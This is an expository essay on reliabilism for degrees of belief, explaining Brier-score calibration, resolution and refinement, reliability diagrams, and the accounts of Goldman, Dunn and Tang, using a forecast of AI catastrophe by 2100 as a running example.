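# Reliability for Degrees of Belief: Calibration, Accuracy and the Forecasting of AI Catastrophe

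## Why can a 10 percent forecast not be judged by whether it is true?

Reliabilism is a family of philosophical theories according to which a belief is justified when it comes from a process, or rests on a ground, that tends to lead to truth. Philosophers first developed these theories for beliefs that a person either holds or does not hold. But people also state opinions as probabilities. A forecaster may give a 10 percent probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe by 2100. She does not assert that it will happen or that it will not, and her 10 percent is neither true nor false. At first sight, then, reliabilism cannot judge opinions like hers by how often they are true.

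### The truth ratio

Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a horse race has a true belief but not knowledge, because she could just as easily have guessed wrong. Philosophers traditionally say that she lacks justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a central idea about justification is that justified beliefs are much more likely to be true than unjustified ones, and reliabilists base their whole account of justification on this connection to truth.

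Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the theory its best-known form. Goldman observed that poorly regarded ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, hunches, hasty generalization and confused reasoning, produce error much of the time, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce truth. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. As a first approximation, he defined reliability as the tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The usual measure is the truth ratio, the share of a process's beliefs that are true. If a person's eyesight gives her 100 beliefs about distant animals and 80 are true, the ratio is 0.8.

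Goldman left the required ratio vague because he thought the ordinary notion of justification was vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it above one half, and presumably well above. It need not reach 1, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. A person who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it from far away, and Goldman traced the difference to how often beliefs formed in each way are false. For reasoning, he required only conditional reliability, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when the premises are true, since no way of reasoning can be expected to produce true conclusions from false premises.

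It matters for forecasting that a process, in Goldman's sense, is a type, meaning something that can run many times. Only a type can yield truth 80 percent of the time, because a single run yields one belief, which is either true or false. Goldman saw that if we describe a process so narrowly that it runs only once, its actual truth ratio must be 1 or 0, however good the thinking was. Epistemologists call the problem of choosing a description the generality problem. For example, when Smith looks out of his window and believes there is a maple tree near his house, we can describe his process as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple on a sunny afternoon, and each of these types may have a different truth ratio.

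The theory does not require a believer to be able to defend her belief, or even to know that it is justified. Laurence BonJour challenged this with the example of Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is perfectly reliable but who has no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, and many readers feel that this belief is unjustified. Some reliabilists answer that justification requires more than reliability, and others that people judge Norman harshly because clairvoyance resembles powers they have already learned to distrust. This dispute is about whether a high truth ratio is enough to justify a belief. A forecast in percent raises an earlier problem, because it is unclear what its truth ratio would be.

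### The expert as someone with many true beliefs

Experts can be defined in a similar way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could decide which of two disagreeing specialists to trust, so he needed to distinguish an expert from someone with the reputation of one. He first proposed that an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. He then added that an expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, because avoiding a few errors does not make someone an expert when nearly everyone is full of errors about the subject. Finally, an expert must have the skill to reach true answers to new questions in the field.

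*What Do Experts Know* objects that knowing more than most people is not enough to make someone an expert. Anyone who has taken a college chemistry course probably knows more chemistry than most people, but most of those students are not chemistry experts. One fix is to require a very high rank, perhaps the 99.99th percentile.

Whatever the threshold, Goldman's definition of expertise counts true beliefs. It also counts "high degrees of belief" in true propositions, so it works for a chemist who is nearly certain of many truths. It works much less well for a specialist whose honest answers to the questions people bring her are 10 percent, 35 percent and 60 percent. She has hardly any high degrees of belief to count, and it would be odd to deny her expertise for that reason when the questions themselves are uncertain.

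### Credence, and a forecaster who says 10 percent

A degree of belief is also called a credence. Weng Hong Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, explains it as the strength of a person's confidence in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (absolute confidence that it is false) to 1 (absolute confidence that it is true). Someone who is fairly sure that the train will be late may have a credence of 0.8 that it will. Someone equally confident in heads and tails has a credence of 0.5 in each.

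A credence of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1 is neither true nor false, even though the proposition about the train is one or the other. So it makes no sense to ask what share of a person's credences are true.

Suppose the forecaster with a credence of 0.1 in an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100 defines a catastrophe as an event, with AI as its main cause, that kills at least a tenth of all living people within five years. (That tenth is unrelated to her credence.) With today's population this means more than 800 million deaths, so a financial crash or a regional war would not count, even if AI caused it. Under this definition her proposition is true or false, or will be when the deadline passes, but her credence in it is still neither.

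Neither outcome would refute a forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century, because she gave some probability to both. The same is true of a second forecaster who gives 1 percent. Only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent could turn out to be false. The outcome would still be some evidence for one forecast over the other. A catastrophe is ten times as probable on the first forecast as on the second, so it would favor the first. No catastrophe would favor the second, but only by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is weak evidence.

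Treating her forecast as a true or false belief that the objective chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent assumes that there is such a chance. Even if there is, nobody could work out what it is from whether a catastrophe happens.

### Why counting true propositions fails

Although credences are not true or false, the propositions they concern are. Tang uses an example about rain to show that a process that assigns credences is not reliable simply because a high proportion of those propositions turn out to be true.

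A resident of a certain city knows that it rains there on 90 percent of days, but for each day of the coming month has a credence of only 0.51 that it will rain. It then rains every day that month. Every proposition was true, so the resident has a perfect truth ratio under the proposed measure. Yet the credences are plainly unjustified, because someone who knows how often it rains there should have been far more confident.

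One might soften the verdict by saying only that 0.51 is better justified than 0.2. Tang grants that justification comes in degrees, but replies that counting true propositions then fails to rank those degrees. Given what the resident knows, 0.9 is better justified than 0.8, and 0.8 is better justified than 0.51. The count is the same in all three cases because the propositions are the same.

For low credences, counting true propositions errs in the other direction, by making a well-calibrated forecaster look unreliable. Suppose someone gives 10 percent to each of 100 unrelated events, and ten of them occur. Only a tenth of her propositions were true, but that is the share she should have expected given her credences.

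Counting true propositions also leads to double counting. A person who gives 0.1 to a catastrophe will normally give 0.9 to there being none. Exactly one proposition in each such pair is true, so if both are counted, everyone gets a ratio of one half. Tang mentions a possible remedy, which is to count only credences above 0.5. This removes the double counting but does not help to compare forecasters. Those who give a catastrophe 1, 10 and 49 percent would be counted as having credences of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.51 in "no catastrophe". All three would get the same score, one out of one if the century passes without a catastrophe and zero out of one if it does not.

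A count of correct forecasts records only whether each probability was above or below one half and ignores how far it was from one half. For a forecast of a rare event, that distance carries nearly all the information.

### Matching frequencies and being close to the truth

Calibration and accuracy are two possible replacements for the truth ratio. Calibration is how well a person's credences match frequencies. If she is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things to which she gives 10 percent will happen. Accuracy is how close her credences are to the truth, where the ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the credence and the ideal.

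Jeffrey Dunn observes in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* that for plain beliefs nobody had to choose between calibration and accuracy, because a process with a high truth ratio does well on both. Suppose 80 of 100 plain beliefs are true, and treat each belief as a credence of 1. The stated confidence is 1 and the frequency of truth is 0.8, so the mismatch is 0.2. The squared distance from the truth is 0 for each true belief and 1 for each false one, so it also averages 0.2. Both measures therefore equal the share of false beliefs.

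If the person instead has a credence of 0.8 in each of the same 100 propositions, her credences match the frequency of truths exactly, because 80 percent of the propositions are true. But her credences are still some distance from the truth. The squared distance is 0.04 for each of the 80 truths and 0.64 for each of the 20 falsehoods, which gives an average of 0.16. Someone who gave 1 to all the truths and 0 to all the falsehoods would also match the frequencies exactly, but would have an average squared distance of 0. A reliabilist about credences therefore has to decide whether matching frequencies or being close to the truth, if either, plays the role for credences that truth plays for beliefs.

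A match with frequencies also differs from closeness to the truth in needing many cases. Bas van Fraassen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes a weather forecaster who announces in the morning that the probability of rain is 0.8. Whether or not it rains that day, the result doesn't show how good a forecaster he is. Judging that requires looking at his performance over a longer period. Closeness to the truth is defined for a single credence, so in 2101 the forecaster who said 10 percent will turn out to have been either 0.1 or 0.9 away from the truth.

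### A person, a method and a single credence

People who call a forecast reliable may be assessing different things. Dunn notes that Goldman assesses processes of belief formation in his early work and entire psychological systems in a later book, while John Greco assesses a person's stable dispositions. When a forecaster says 10 percent, one may be asking whether she is reliable, whether the method she used is reliable, or whether this one credence is.

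Assessing a person means looking at her answers to many questions, as in Goldman's definition of an expert. The result does not automatically apply to each of her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who is generally unreliable about a subject may still form a particular belief about it by an extremely reliable process. Conversely, someone with a superb record on elections and inflation may have settled on 10 percent for AI catastrophe because a friend said so.

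Her method might be to ask how often earlier technologies caused mass death and then adjust for what seems new about AI. The generality problem arises again because this method can be described narrowly or broadly. If it is "estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100", it covers one event and will never have more than one outcome to check it against. We could instead call it "starting from past frequencies and adjusting", which covers thousands of questions with known answers, on subjects such as elections and epidemics, but it is far from clear that success on those questions is strong evidence of reliability on this one.

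We can't check a single 10 percent credence against a frequency. We can measure its distance from the truth once the outcome is known, but someone who drew the number 10 out of a hat would be just as far off. Any reason to trust the forecaster's 10 percent more must come from how she reached it or from what is known about her.

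## How are calibration and discrimination measured?

The usual way to grade a forecaster's probabilities on many questions with known outcomes is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. The score combines calibration, the ability to give probabilities that match frequencies, with discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. In the 1960s and 1970s meteorologists found a way to separate the two, which shows how forecasters with very different abilities can earn the same score.

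### The Brier score

The Brier score of a forecasting record is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.1 scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it does not. A perfect record scores 0, and the worst possible record, in which the forecaster was certain and wrong every time, scores 1. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a person expects the best score only if she states the credence she holds.

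Anyone can get a Brier score of exactly 0.25 by saying 0.5 every time, because the squared difference is then 0.25 whatever happens. Some serious forecasts do worse. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* reports a Brier score above 0.25 for EuroSCORE, a standard risk score for heart surgery, when used to make predictions about 499 patients.

### Splitting the score

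Sanders (1963) treated forecasting as two tasks: sorting cases into groups and labeling each group with a probability. The Brier score splits along the same line. Take all the questions to which a forecaster gave the same probability f, and suppose that a share d of them came true. She scores (1 − f)² on that share and f² on the rest, so her average score in the group is

d(1 − f)² + (1 − d)f² = d − 2df + f² = (f − d)² + d(1 − d).

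The quantity (f − d)² is the error in her label, and it is zero when the stated probability equals the observed frequency. The quantity d(1 − d) does not contain f at all. It measures how mixed the group is, from 0 if all or none of the events happened to 0.25 if half of them did. Averaging both quantities over all her groups, with each group weighted by its number of questions, gives

Brier score = calibration term + refinement.

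Lower scores are better for both calibration and refinement. Although refinement depends only on outcomes, the forecaster affects it by deciding which questions go into the same group, as Yates (1982) points out in *External Correspondence*. Her refinement is 0 if she never gives the same probability to something that happens and something that does not.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy took a further step in 1973 by comparing refinement with the base rate, b, the share of all the questions that came true. The average of d(1 − d) over the groups is b minus the average of d². The average squared distance between the group frequencies and the base rate, which Murphy called resolution, is the average of d² minus b². Adding the two gives b − b², so refinement equals b(1 − b) minus resolution. The Brier score then has three parts:

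Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty here is b(1 − b), which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. Resolution is subtracted because more of it is better. Meteorologists usually call the calibration term "reliability", a word that reliabilists use more broadly for a tendency to lead to truth.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, explains the three parts more simply by relabeling the forecasts, replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. The calibration term is how much this relabeling improves the Brier score. Resolution is how much better the relabeled forecasts score than a forecaster who always states the base rate, and uncertainty is that forecaster's score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper scoring rule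 can be split in the same way.

Ignoring uncertainty can lead to the wrong ranking of two forecasters. In an example from Yates, one diagnostician has a Brier score of 0.13 and another has 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10 percent of the first one's patients had the disease, so he would have scored 0.09 by stating the base rate every time. Among the second one's patients, 45 percent had it, and stating the base rate would have scored 0.2475. So the second diagnostician did better than the base rate, while the first did worse. The effect is extreme for rare events. If one event in a hundred happens, a person who always says 0 gets a Brier score of 0.01 without showing any ability.

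### Three forecasters

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, and 10 of the events happen. The base rate is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

Forecaster A gives every question a probability of 0.1. Forecaster B gives 0.4 to 20 questions, of which 8 come true, and 0.025 to the other 80, of which 2 come true. Forecaster C sorts the questions into the same two groups as B, but gives 0.7 to the first group and 0.1 to the second.

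A has one group, and its frequency matches her label, so her calibration term is 0. Her group is as mixed as the whole set of questions, so her refinement is 0.09. B's labels also match the frequencies, so her calibration term is 0 too, but her groups are less mixed. The 20 questions contribute 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048 to her refinement and the 80 questions contribute 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0195, for a total of 0.0675. C has the same groups and therefore the same refinement, but her labels are too high by 0.3 and 0.075, so her calibration term is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225.

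| Forecaster | Calibration term | Refinement | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |

A and C tie for opposite reasons. A knows how often such events happen but not which ones will happen. C separates likelier events from less likely ones, and those in her upper group happen 16 times as often as those in her lower group. But she overstates the risk in both groups, which exactly cancels what she gained by sorting.

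Events that A gives a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, while those that C gives the same chance happen one time in forty. If the forecaster who gives 10 percent to an AI catastrophe has a record like C's, and if that record is relevant to this question, then we should read her 10 percent as 2.5 percent.

### Which of them is the expert?

A is better calibrated than C, so A is more reliable if, as Dunn argues, the reliability of a credence consists in its calibration. Yet most people making a decision would rather have C's forecasts. Suppose an inspector has time to check only 20 of the 100 cases. If she picks the ones to which C gave 0.7, she finds 8 of the 10 events. A's forecasts give her no reason to pick one case over another, and 20 cases chosen at random would contain 2 events on average.

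C's fault is also easier to repair. Anyone with her record can replace 0.7 with 0.4 and 0.1 with 0.025 to get B's forecasts. Replacing probabilities doesn't work for A, because any new value would apply to all 100 questions alike. More generally, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can always in principle fix calibration but cannot improve resolution.

Yates compares two market analysts in an extreme example. When the first says a stock has a 20 percent chance of rising, it rises 20 percent of the time, and when he says 70 percent, it rises 70 percent of the time. When the second says 20 percent, the price always rises, and when he says 70 percent, it never does. Yates thinks a smart investor should hire the second analyst despite his absurd numbers, because an investor who knows the pattern can predict every price movement. He complains that psychologists studied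 almost nothing but calibration. He notes that in weather forecasting, Sanders found that the calibration term made up a much smaller part of the Brier score than refinement did. Sanders also found that forecasts four days ahead were worse than forecasts one day ahead mainly because they had less resolution.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives a real counterpart to C. It compares forecasts of next-day rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, for 86 days in the summer of 2016. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the world's leading systems, had a Brier score of 0.266. That was worse than the 0.244 for stating the base rate every day and the 0.234 for a simple reference forecast. The European forecasts were better than the reference forecast at telling wet days from dry ones, with a resolution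 of 0.044 against 0.032. Their poor Brier score came from a calibration term of 0.066. Statistical correction cut that term to 0.018 and the Brier score to 0.232, though resolution also fell, to 0.030.

Relabeling requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Without that record, someone who hears C's forecast can't know that she overstates. Relabeling also uses past outcomes to correct future forecasts, but in a short record some of the apparent differences between groups are due to chance and will not recur. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that a split calculated from a limited record makes the score that relabeling could achieve look better than it is.

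A's knowledge is also worth something. Someone who gives the same probability c every time has a Brier score of b(1 − b) + (c − b)², so she needs to know roughly what the base rate b is to score well. Always saying 0.3 on the 100 questions above would score 0.13. Yates notes that a banker has a good idea of how many personal loans go into default, while most laypeople have none. He also asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13, so giving it a 0.65 chance every time would have scored 0.2275. Only nine of the 38 people did better than that, and 15 did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying one half.

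Still, C has a better claim than A to be the expert. Goldman required an expert to be skilled at reaching true answers to new questions, and C's ability to tell cases apart is much closer to that skill than A's knowledge of a single frequency. B can also tell cases apart and, unlike C, gives numbers that a listener can take at face value.

### Sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose preferring the calibrated forecaster with the sharpest forecasts, a rule that would select B. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. They were mainly concerned with quantities such as wind speed, for which a sharp forecast gives a narrow range. For a yes-or-no question, a sharp forecast gives a probability near 0 or 1.

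In one simulation, two forecasters predict a random quantity 10,000 times, and the average around which it varies changes each time. One forecaster knows the current average and gives a narrow range around it. The other ignores it and always gives the same wide range, based on how the quantity varies over the long run. Both pass the standard calibration check, so the first forecaster's greater knowledge is visible in its narrower ranges but not in the result of the check.

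The rule requires calibration first because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. A person who says 0 to all 100 questions is as sharp as possible, but her Brier score is 0.10, slightly worse than A's. For calibrated forecasters, though, sharpness and refinement are equivalent. When f equals d in every group, refinement is the average of f(1 − f), which gets smaller as the forecasts move toward 0 and 1. Under the rule, C would not be chosen as she stands, even though relabeling would turn her into B.

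### Reading a reliability diagram

Forecasters usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis shows the observed frequency, with one point for each group of forecasts. If the frequencies match the forecasts, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the forecaster overstated the probability, and a point above it means she understated it.

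Many diagrams also include a horizontal line at the base rate. The calibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared distance from the points to the horizontal line. Both averages weight each point by the number of forecasts it represents.

A's diagram has a single point, at 0.1 on both axes, where the diagonal crosses the horizontal line. B's has two points on the diagonal, one at 0.4 and one at 0.025. C's two points are at the same heights as B's but further to the right, at 0.7 and 0.1, so both are below the diagonal. Relabeling moves points sideways onto the diagonal without changing their heights.

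With perfect discrimination, every point would be at a height of 0 or 1. Yates reproduces the diagram of a Chicago weather forecaster who predicted rain or snow 12 hours ahead. The points were much closer to the diagonal than to heights of 0 or 1. A glance at such a diagram can make a forecaster seem more skilled than they are, because people look for points near the diagonal and pay less attention to how far the points spread up and down.

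### Bins and chance

In the example of A, B and C, all the questions in a group got exactly the same probability. Real forecasters use many different numbers, and a computer model may never produce the same one twice. The split then gives nonsense if it is applied literally. Suppose A varied her answers slightly and said 0.1001, 0.1002 and so on. Every group would contain one question and have an observed frequency of 0 or 1. Her resolution would come out as perfect and her whole score of 0.09 would be attributed to poor calibration, although her forecasts had hardly changed.

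The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts into bins, for example all those from 0.1 to 0.2. Siegert points out that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the calculation treats every forecast in a bin as if it were the bin's average. The choice of bins is a more serious problem, because a researcher could make the same forecaster look well or badly calibrated just by changing the number of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted one set of 92 rain forecasts from Niamey using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and got three drastically different diagrams. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts did not remove the instability.

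Their own method uses the data to determine the bins. It assumes that events should not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. It sorts the forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls from one to the next. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on 20 questions each, and 3, 6 and 4 of the events happen. The frequencies are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20. The drop from 0.30 to 0.20 breaks the assumption, so the method merges those two groups into one with a frequency of 10 out of 40, or 0.25. In the Niamey data, it merged all the European system's forecasts between about 17 and 38 percent into one bin, in which it rained only 12.5 percent of the time.

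This removes the arbitrary choice but not the effects of chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have points off the diagonal, and a bin with few forecasts can be far from it. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add a band around the diagonal. One way to construct it is to simulate outcomes many times, assuming the stated probabilities are right, and record how far the resulting points fall from the diagonal. Points well outside the band suggest real miscalibration.

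The method assumes that the questions are independent, or at least interchangeable, but questions about politics or technology often are not. For example, ten questions that all depend on the result of one election provide little more evidence than one question.

### Forecasts below 5 percent

Low probabilities are especially hard to check. If a reliability diagram has ten equal bins, forecasts of 1 percent and 9 percent fall into the same bin, so the diagram cannot show whether the forecaster was right to distinguish them. Narrower bins separate the forecasts but may contain hardly any events.

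B gave 0.025 to 80 questions, and 2 of the events happened. Even if 0.025 was the right probability for each and the questions were independent, there was a 13 percent chance that none of the events would happen and a 5 percent chance that five or more would. So the observed frequency could easily have been 0 or 6 percent without any mistake on her part. This spread is small in absolute terms, but people usually care about ratios when probabilities are low. For example, a 4 percent chance of an AI catastrophe is four times the risk of a 1 percent chance.

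The Brier score barely registers such an error. Saying 0.01 when the frequency is 0.04 adds 0.0009 to the calibration term for those questions, the same amount as saying 0.50 when the frequency is 0.53. (The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, treats the two errors differently.)

Better binning does not help much here. If none of the events that a forecaster rated below 3 percent happened, the method of Dimitriadis and colleagues assigns all those forecasts an observed frequency of 0. We then cannot tell from her record whether she was right to say 2 percent on some of those questions and 0.1 percent on others.

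## Is a reliable credence a calibrated one or an accurate one?

Most philosophers who have extended reliabilism to credences think that a good credence matches a frequency. They disagree about which frequency it should match and why the match matters. Some think that calibration itself makes a credence reliable, while others think that calibration matters only because it brings a person closer to the truth.

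### Ramsey's toadstools and Goldman's changes of mind

Frank Ramsey proposed a standard of this kind in 1926, half a century before Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?*. In his essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey said that the highest ideal would be to have only true opinions and to be certain of them, but that this ideal suits God better than human beings. People think by habit, so he asked which habits would be best for them. Suppose a man forms an opinion about whether a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and will always think the same way about yellow toadstools. Ramsey answered that the man's degree of belief should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

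Ramsey treated memory in the same way. How much confidence a person should place in a feeling of remembering depends on how often such feelings go with events that really happened. He wrote that a habit deserves praise or blame according to whether the degrees of belief it produces are "near or far from the actual proportion in which the habit leads to truth". We then praise or blame a single opinion according to how we judge the habit that produced it.

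Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, stresses that Ramsey wanted a degree of belief to match the actual frequency, whether or not the person knows that frequency. Someone who has never counted toadstools can therefore have a reasonable degree of belief about them. Ramsey also had a practical reason for wanting the match. A credence of 0.6 leads a person to act in the way that would be best if she faced the same situation ten times and the proposition were true in six of them. Tang supports this by arguing that someone who overestimates how often an action succeeds may keep choosing it over a better one, and will almost certainly be worse off in the long run.

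Dunn recounts that Goldman changed his mind more than once about what makes credences reliable. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman considered calling a set of credences reliable if it is well calibrated, but rejected the idea because calibration seemed too easy. If 70 percent of the propositions a person has opinions about are true, she can be perfectly calibrated by giving each a credence of 0.7. In later work he turned to closeness to the truth, which he called degree of truth-possession. By 2012 he again showed some support for calibration.

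Goldman measured closeness by the unsquared distance between a credence and the truth. This measure is not strictly proper. A person with a credence of 0.7 in each of several propositions expects an average distance of 0.42 if she keeps those credences, but only 0.3 if she raises them all to 1. She would have to regard any process that gives moderate credences as less reliable than it could be. The Brier score avoids this problem, so Dunn uses it to state the accuracy view in a stronger form before arguing against it.

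### Blue jays and cardinals

Dunn's main example is about recognizing birds. Process a responds to any blue patch among the branches by giving 0.95 to the proposition that a blue jay is there. Few other things in trees are blue, and there is a blue jay 95 percent of the time. When process b detects a red patch, it produces a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal. Berries are red too, so there is a cardinal only 70 percent of the time. Process a\* is an underconfident version of a that detects the same blue patches but produces a credence of only 0.6 that there is a blue jay.

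| Process | Credence | Frequency of truth | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (blue jays) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| b (cardinals) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| a\* (underconfident about blue jays) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 |

If reliability were average accuracy, a\* would be more reliable than b, and a reliabilist would have to say that its credences are better justified. Dunn finds this absurd. No credence in response to red patches would be more accurate on average than 0.7, whereas a\* would be more accurate if it raised its credence. As the refinement column shows, a\* ranks above b only because blue patches are better evidence of blue jays than red patches are of cardinals.

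One could reply that reliabilists already accept something similar about plain beliefs, since a person in a bad enough environment may have hardly any justified ones. Dunn answers that someone who can only believe or not believe that there is a cardinal will be wrong in 30 percent of the cases in which she believes it, while someone with credences can lower her confidence to fit the evidence. It is therefore implausible that weak evidence leaves her with no justified credence.

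The problem affects moderate credences in general. If 60 percent of the propositions are true, the best fixed credence is 0.6, and a process that always gives it has a Brier score of 0.24. If 90 percent are true, the best fixed credence is 0.9, and the score is 0.09. Forecasts of 10 percent that match the frequency exactly also score 0.09, while forecasts of 1 percent that match exactly score 0.0099. On the accuracy view, the 1 percent forecasts would be more reliable merely because they concern rarer events. Dunn argues that changing the scoring rule would not help, because a higher credence in a true proposition scores better under any rule that rewards closeness to the truth.

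### Dunn's definition

Dunn concludes that a process's reliability is its calibration term, where 0 is a perfect score. He calculates this term from all the credences the process produces in the actual world and would produce in nearby possible situations.

The reference to possible situations is meant to exclude luck. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to the first, third and fifth students who ask him a question each day, and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane often asks him questions and has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor. All the beliefs she has formed this way are true, but her method is not reliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier or later.

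To assess her method, Dunn varies when she visits but keeps the professor's pattern of lying. More generally, he holds fixed the process and any non-accidental regularities, such as laws of nature, and varies the rest. He admits it is hard to say how much to vary. His standard is hypothetical calibration, the match between credences and the frequency of truth across many similar possible cases. A forecaster's actual record is evidence of this calibration, often the best available, but a good record can also be due to luck.

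This lets Dunn answer Goldman's objection about the person who assigns credence 0.7 to every proposition. If 70 percent of those propositions are true only by chance, the share will be different in nearby situations, and she will not be well calibrated across them.

The answer fails for someone who has an opinion about the negation of every proposition she considers. Exactly half of her propositions are true in any possible situation, so she can be perfectly calibrated by giving 0.5 to all of them. Dunn accepts that she is perfectly reliable. He compares her to a man who sees a tiger running toward him and believes only that a tiger either is or is not running toward him. That belief cannot be false, so the man's way of forming beliefs is reliable, though something else is badly wrong with it.

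### A broken finger

The comparison with the tiger suggests that a process can be reliable and still give people very little information. Dunn's example of broken fingers illustrates this. Of 100 patients with a swollen finger, 70 have a fracture. Process c uses only the swelling and gives each patient a 0.7 probability of a fracture. Process d also uses pain. It gives 0.5 to the 50 patients with little pain, 25 of whom have fractures, and 0.9 to the 50 with severe pain, 45 of whom have fractures.

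If the 70 percent figure is an accident of this group of patients, c is not well calibrated across nearby situations and d is more reliable. But if all three frequencies are stable, both processes are perfectly calibrated and therefore equally reliable on Dunn's definition, even though any doctor would prefer d.

Dunn replies that doctors want more than reliability from a process. Goldman had distinguished reliability from power, the capacity to produce many true beliefs or to answer a large share of the questions a person wants answered. Dunn tentatively suggests that refinement measures something like power for credences. Processes c and d both have a calibration term of 0, but c has a refinement of 0.21 and d has a refinement of 0.17.

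He makes the same point with two burglar alarms. One responds to a certain sound with a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar, and there is one 60 percent of the time. The other responds to a shadow with a credence of 0.96, and there is a burglar 95 percent of the time. The second alarm is slightly less reliable but much more powerful, and it is the better one to install if both detect about the same share of burglars.

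The case is harder when a doctor can use either process and uses c for a patient in severe pain. His 0.7 comes from a perfectly calibrated process, but he has ignored pain he can plainly see. Dunn says that the doctor would be more justified in using d, because d takes account of everything c does and more. He concedes that this complicates the relation between reliability and justification, but he does not develop the point.

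### Tang on grounds

Tang builds evidence into his account from the start. He first considers three simpler definitions of a justified credence and finds counterexamples to each.

Under the first definition, a process is reliable if its credences tend to match objective probabilities, such as physical chances. This would count against an omniscient being, who gives credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood even when the chances are in between. It would also count against some sensible human judgments. Suppose Jack knowingly says something true 60 percent of the time and something false 40 percent of the time, and the objective probability of everything he says happens to be either 1 or 0. A listener who knows about Jack's habit and has no other evidence should give each of his statements a credence of 0.6, even though this never matches the objective probability.

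The second definition requires a calibrated process. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20 percent of days can satisfy it by saying 0.2 every morning without looking at the weather data. Tang grants that there is something right about the forecaster's 0.2 and that it is better than 0.1. But new evidence can normally defeat a justification, and the forecaster's method stays calibrated no matter how much evidence she ignores.

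The third definition requires a process with a low average Brier score. Any process that sometimes gives an intermediate credence has an average score above 0, so none of its credences could be perfectly justified. But someone who sees a silhouette that may be a horse's makes no mistake in having an intermediate credence that it is a horse. Tang compares her to someone who chooses perfectly rationally but gets a worse outcome through bad luck.

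A defender of the third definition could say that a credence is perfectly justified if no available process has a lower average score. Tang replies that this depends on which processes count as available. If every possible process counts, the standard is too strict, because a slightly better process is nearly always possible. If only the processes a person can use count, it is too lenient. For example, someone who knows that q is false and that p implies q should conclude that p is false. If she is not very confident of this because she cannot follow the reasoning, her inability does not make her credence perfectly justified.

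Tang's own account adapts William Alston's theory that a belief is justified if its ground makes it very probably true. For Tang, a person's credence in a proposition is justified if it meets two conditions:

- She bases the credence on some ground, and it equals or approximates the objective probability that the proposition is true, given that ground.
- She has no more inclusive ground that makes the objective probability significantly different from her credence.

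The second condition deals with ignored evidence. Suppose a woman is confident that there is an elephant in front of her because she seems to see one, but she remembers taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. Her visual experience alone may make an elephant highly probable, but the experience and the memory together do not, so her high credence is unjustified.

By objective probability Tang means a hypothetical frequency, the share of similar cases in which a credence with the same ground would be in a true proposition. He avoids physical chances because, on some prominent views, they are all 0 or 1 in a deterministic universe. He avoids logical probabilities because people may be unable to explain them without already relying on the notion of justification. (An event that can happen only once makes it harder to say which cases are similar.)

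The account gives the verdicts Tang wants. The listener's 0.6 is justified because Jack's statements are true 60 percent of the time. The forecaster's 0.2 is unjustified on any day when the data she ignores make rain much more or much less likely than 0.2. Someone who sees the silhouette can be perfectly justified in an intermediate credence.

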